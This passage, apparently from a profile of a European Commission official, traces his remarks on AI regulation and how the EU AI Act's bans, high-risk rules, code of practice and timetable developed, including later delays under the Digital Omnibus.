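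The most pointed question came from a participant who asked whether the EU was putting technology ahead of privacy, since a leaked draft of the White Paper had included a temporary ban on facial recognition and the final version did not. Ulbrich answered that the paper had gone through about 27 drafts and that only the leaked one, the thirteenth or fourteenth, had mentioned a moratorium. If he was right, the Commission briefly considered a ban but never settled on it, though he was an official defending the document.

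Ulbrich said the technology was not ready for wide use, but he did not think "we" were politically ready for a ban. He said he did not know how much liberty Europeans would give up for security, which was why the Commission was asking them.

Ulbrich also expected borderline cases under any future law, and thought national authorities would judge them better than a central one because they knew the local circumstances. The AI Act largely follows that approach for AI systems, though not for general-purpose models.

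### Conferences from 2021

Ulbrich spoke at Bruegel's debate "AI regulation at the service of industrial policy?" on 22 April 2021, which was about the role the EU should play in regulating AI. He was also listed in the programmes of the RGC conference in 2023 and of ITAPA in Slovakia. No recording or summary of his remarks at any of the three events appears to be public.

He also appears to have made no public statements on AI liability or on risks from advanced AI. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in September 2022, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Chambers' *The EU’s approach to AI liability*.

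### Explaining the AI Act, November 2024

In November 2024 Ulbrich explained the EU's new AI law to the network of European Digital Innovation Hubs, centres that help companies and public bodies adopt digital technology. The agenda allotted 25 minutes for his talk and 20 for questions, but the published slides include neither the questions nor his answers.

The slides are probably shared AI Office material. A presentation by the European AI Office (2026) has almost the same timetable and list of priorities. The notes in Ulbrich's file also describe applications to work on the code of practice as still under review, while the slide above them reports that the chairs have been selected. Another slide places regulated products in Annex II, as in the 2021 proposal, although the final Act puts them in Annex I. Someone had evidently updated an older presentation, so its wording is weak evidence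 of what Ulbrich thought.

Besides the bans already described, the slides cover three others:

- using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with an exception for labelling in law enforcement
- predicting from profiling alone, without objective facts, that a person will commit a crime
- manipulating people through subliminal techniques or by exploiting their vulnerabilities

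Commission staff had decided against a ban on predictive policing in the impact assessment, so the ban was added during the negotiations. It allows systems that also use objective facts. The European Commission's *AI Act* now lists nine banned practices. The newest, which the Digital Omnibus added with effect from 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

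The high-risk list includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border management and the courts. It also covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so it affects the industry Ulbrich addressed in 2019.

Suppose a life insurer buys software that estimates each applicant's risk and sets the premium. The AI Act lists this use as high-risk, but makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* explains that the Commission has drafted guidelines on this exception. The insurer's software is still high-risk because it profiles people, and the Act does not allow the exception for systems that do so.

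The software company is the provider, so the requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy apply to it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says that if the company follows the EU's harmonised standards, the law presumes it has met the requirements they cover. It can carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

The insurer is the deployer. Among other duties, it must make sure the data it enters is representative and tell applicants that a high-risk AI system was involved in the decision about them. It must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system, because the Act requires this for some uses, including life and health insurance. If the insurer had built the software itself, it would also have the provider's duties.

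A national authority would supervise all this. The AI Office can supervise a system if the same company made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Even then, the Digital Omnibus leaves financial institutions, law enforcement, border management and the courts to national authorities, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

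The disclosure rules in the slides also apply to some AI that is not high-risk. Systems that generate content must mark it in a machine-readable way, and AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest needs a label.

### The timetable and what happened to it

The slides' dates for the rules were set by the law at the time, but some of the dates for guidelines and the code of practice were only planned.

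| Step | Date in the 2024 slides | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on the bans and on the definition of AI | Before 2 February 2025 | Published in early February, days after the bans took effect |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | By 2 May 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Took effect on time, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 |
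| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The delay to the guidelines mattered little in itself, but companies had to comply with the bans as soon as they took effect, without time to study the official interpretation first.

The code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations. Almost 1,000 people and organisations applied to help write it, and a separate consultation drew about 430 responses. Independent experts chaired the working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, identifying risks, reducing them, and companies' internal risk management. The code came out two months late, but before the rules it explains took effect.

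Parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) remain hard to interpret. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The code requires providers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The paper concentrates on this requirement because it is the part of the code's commitment on risk responsibility that most needs clarification, and it offers companies a checklist.

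When the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission had announced the members of its two advisory bodies, a scientific panel of 60 outside experts and an advisory forum, only two months earlier, on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). According to the 2024 slides, it had planned to start setting up both bodies by early 2025.

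The high-risk rules were delayed longest, and the technical standards were a main reason. In May 2023, before legislators had agreed the final law, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. The slides gave an amended request as the next step. The Commission amended the request in June 2025, about 14 months before the first high-risk rules were due. Without standards, providers would have had to work out for themselves what requirements such as "accuracy" meant in practice.

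In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) presents as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden. Parliament approved a compromise text on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. For the life insurer in the example, the duties now start 16 months later than in Ulbrich's slides.

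The Omnibus also changed some of the rules he had explained. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the AI Act, although the Commission can add similar requirements through the machinery law. Where other product laws already contain similar requirements for AI, the Commission can limit the Act's application. National authorities have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under supervision. The extension for marking AI-generated content was much shorter and ended on 2 December 2026.
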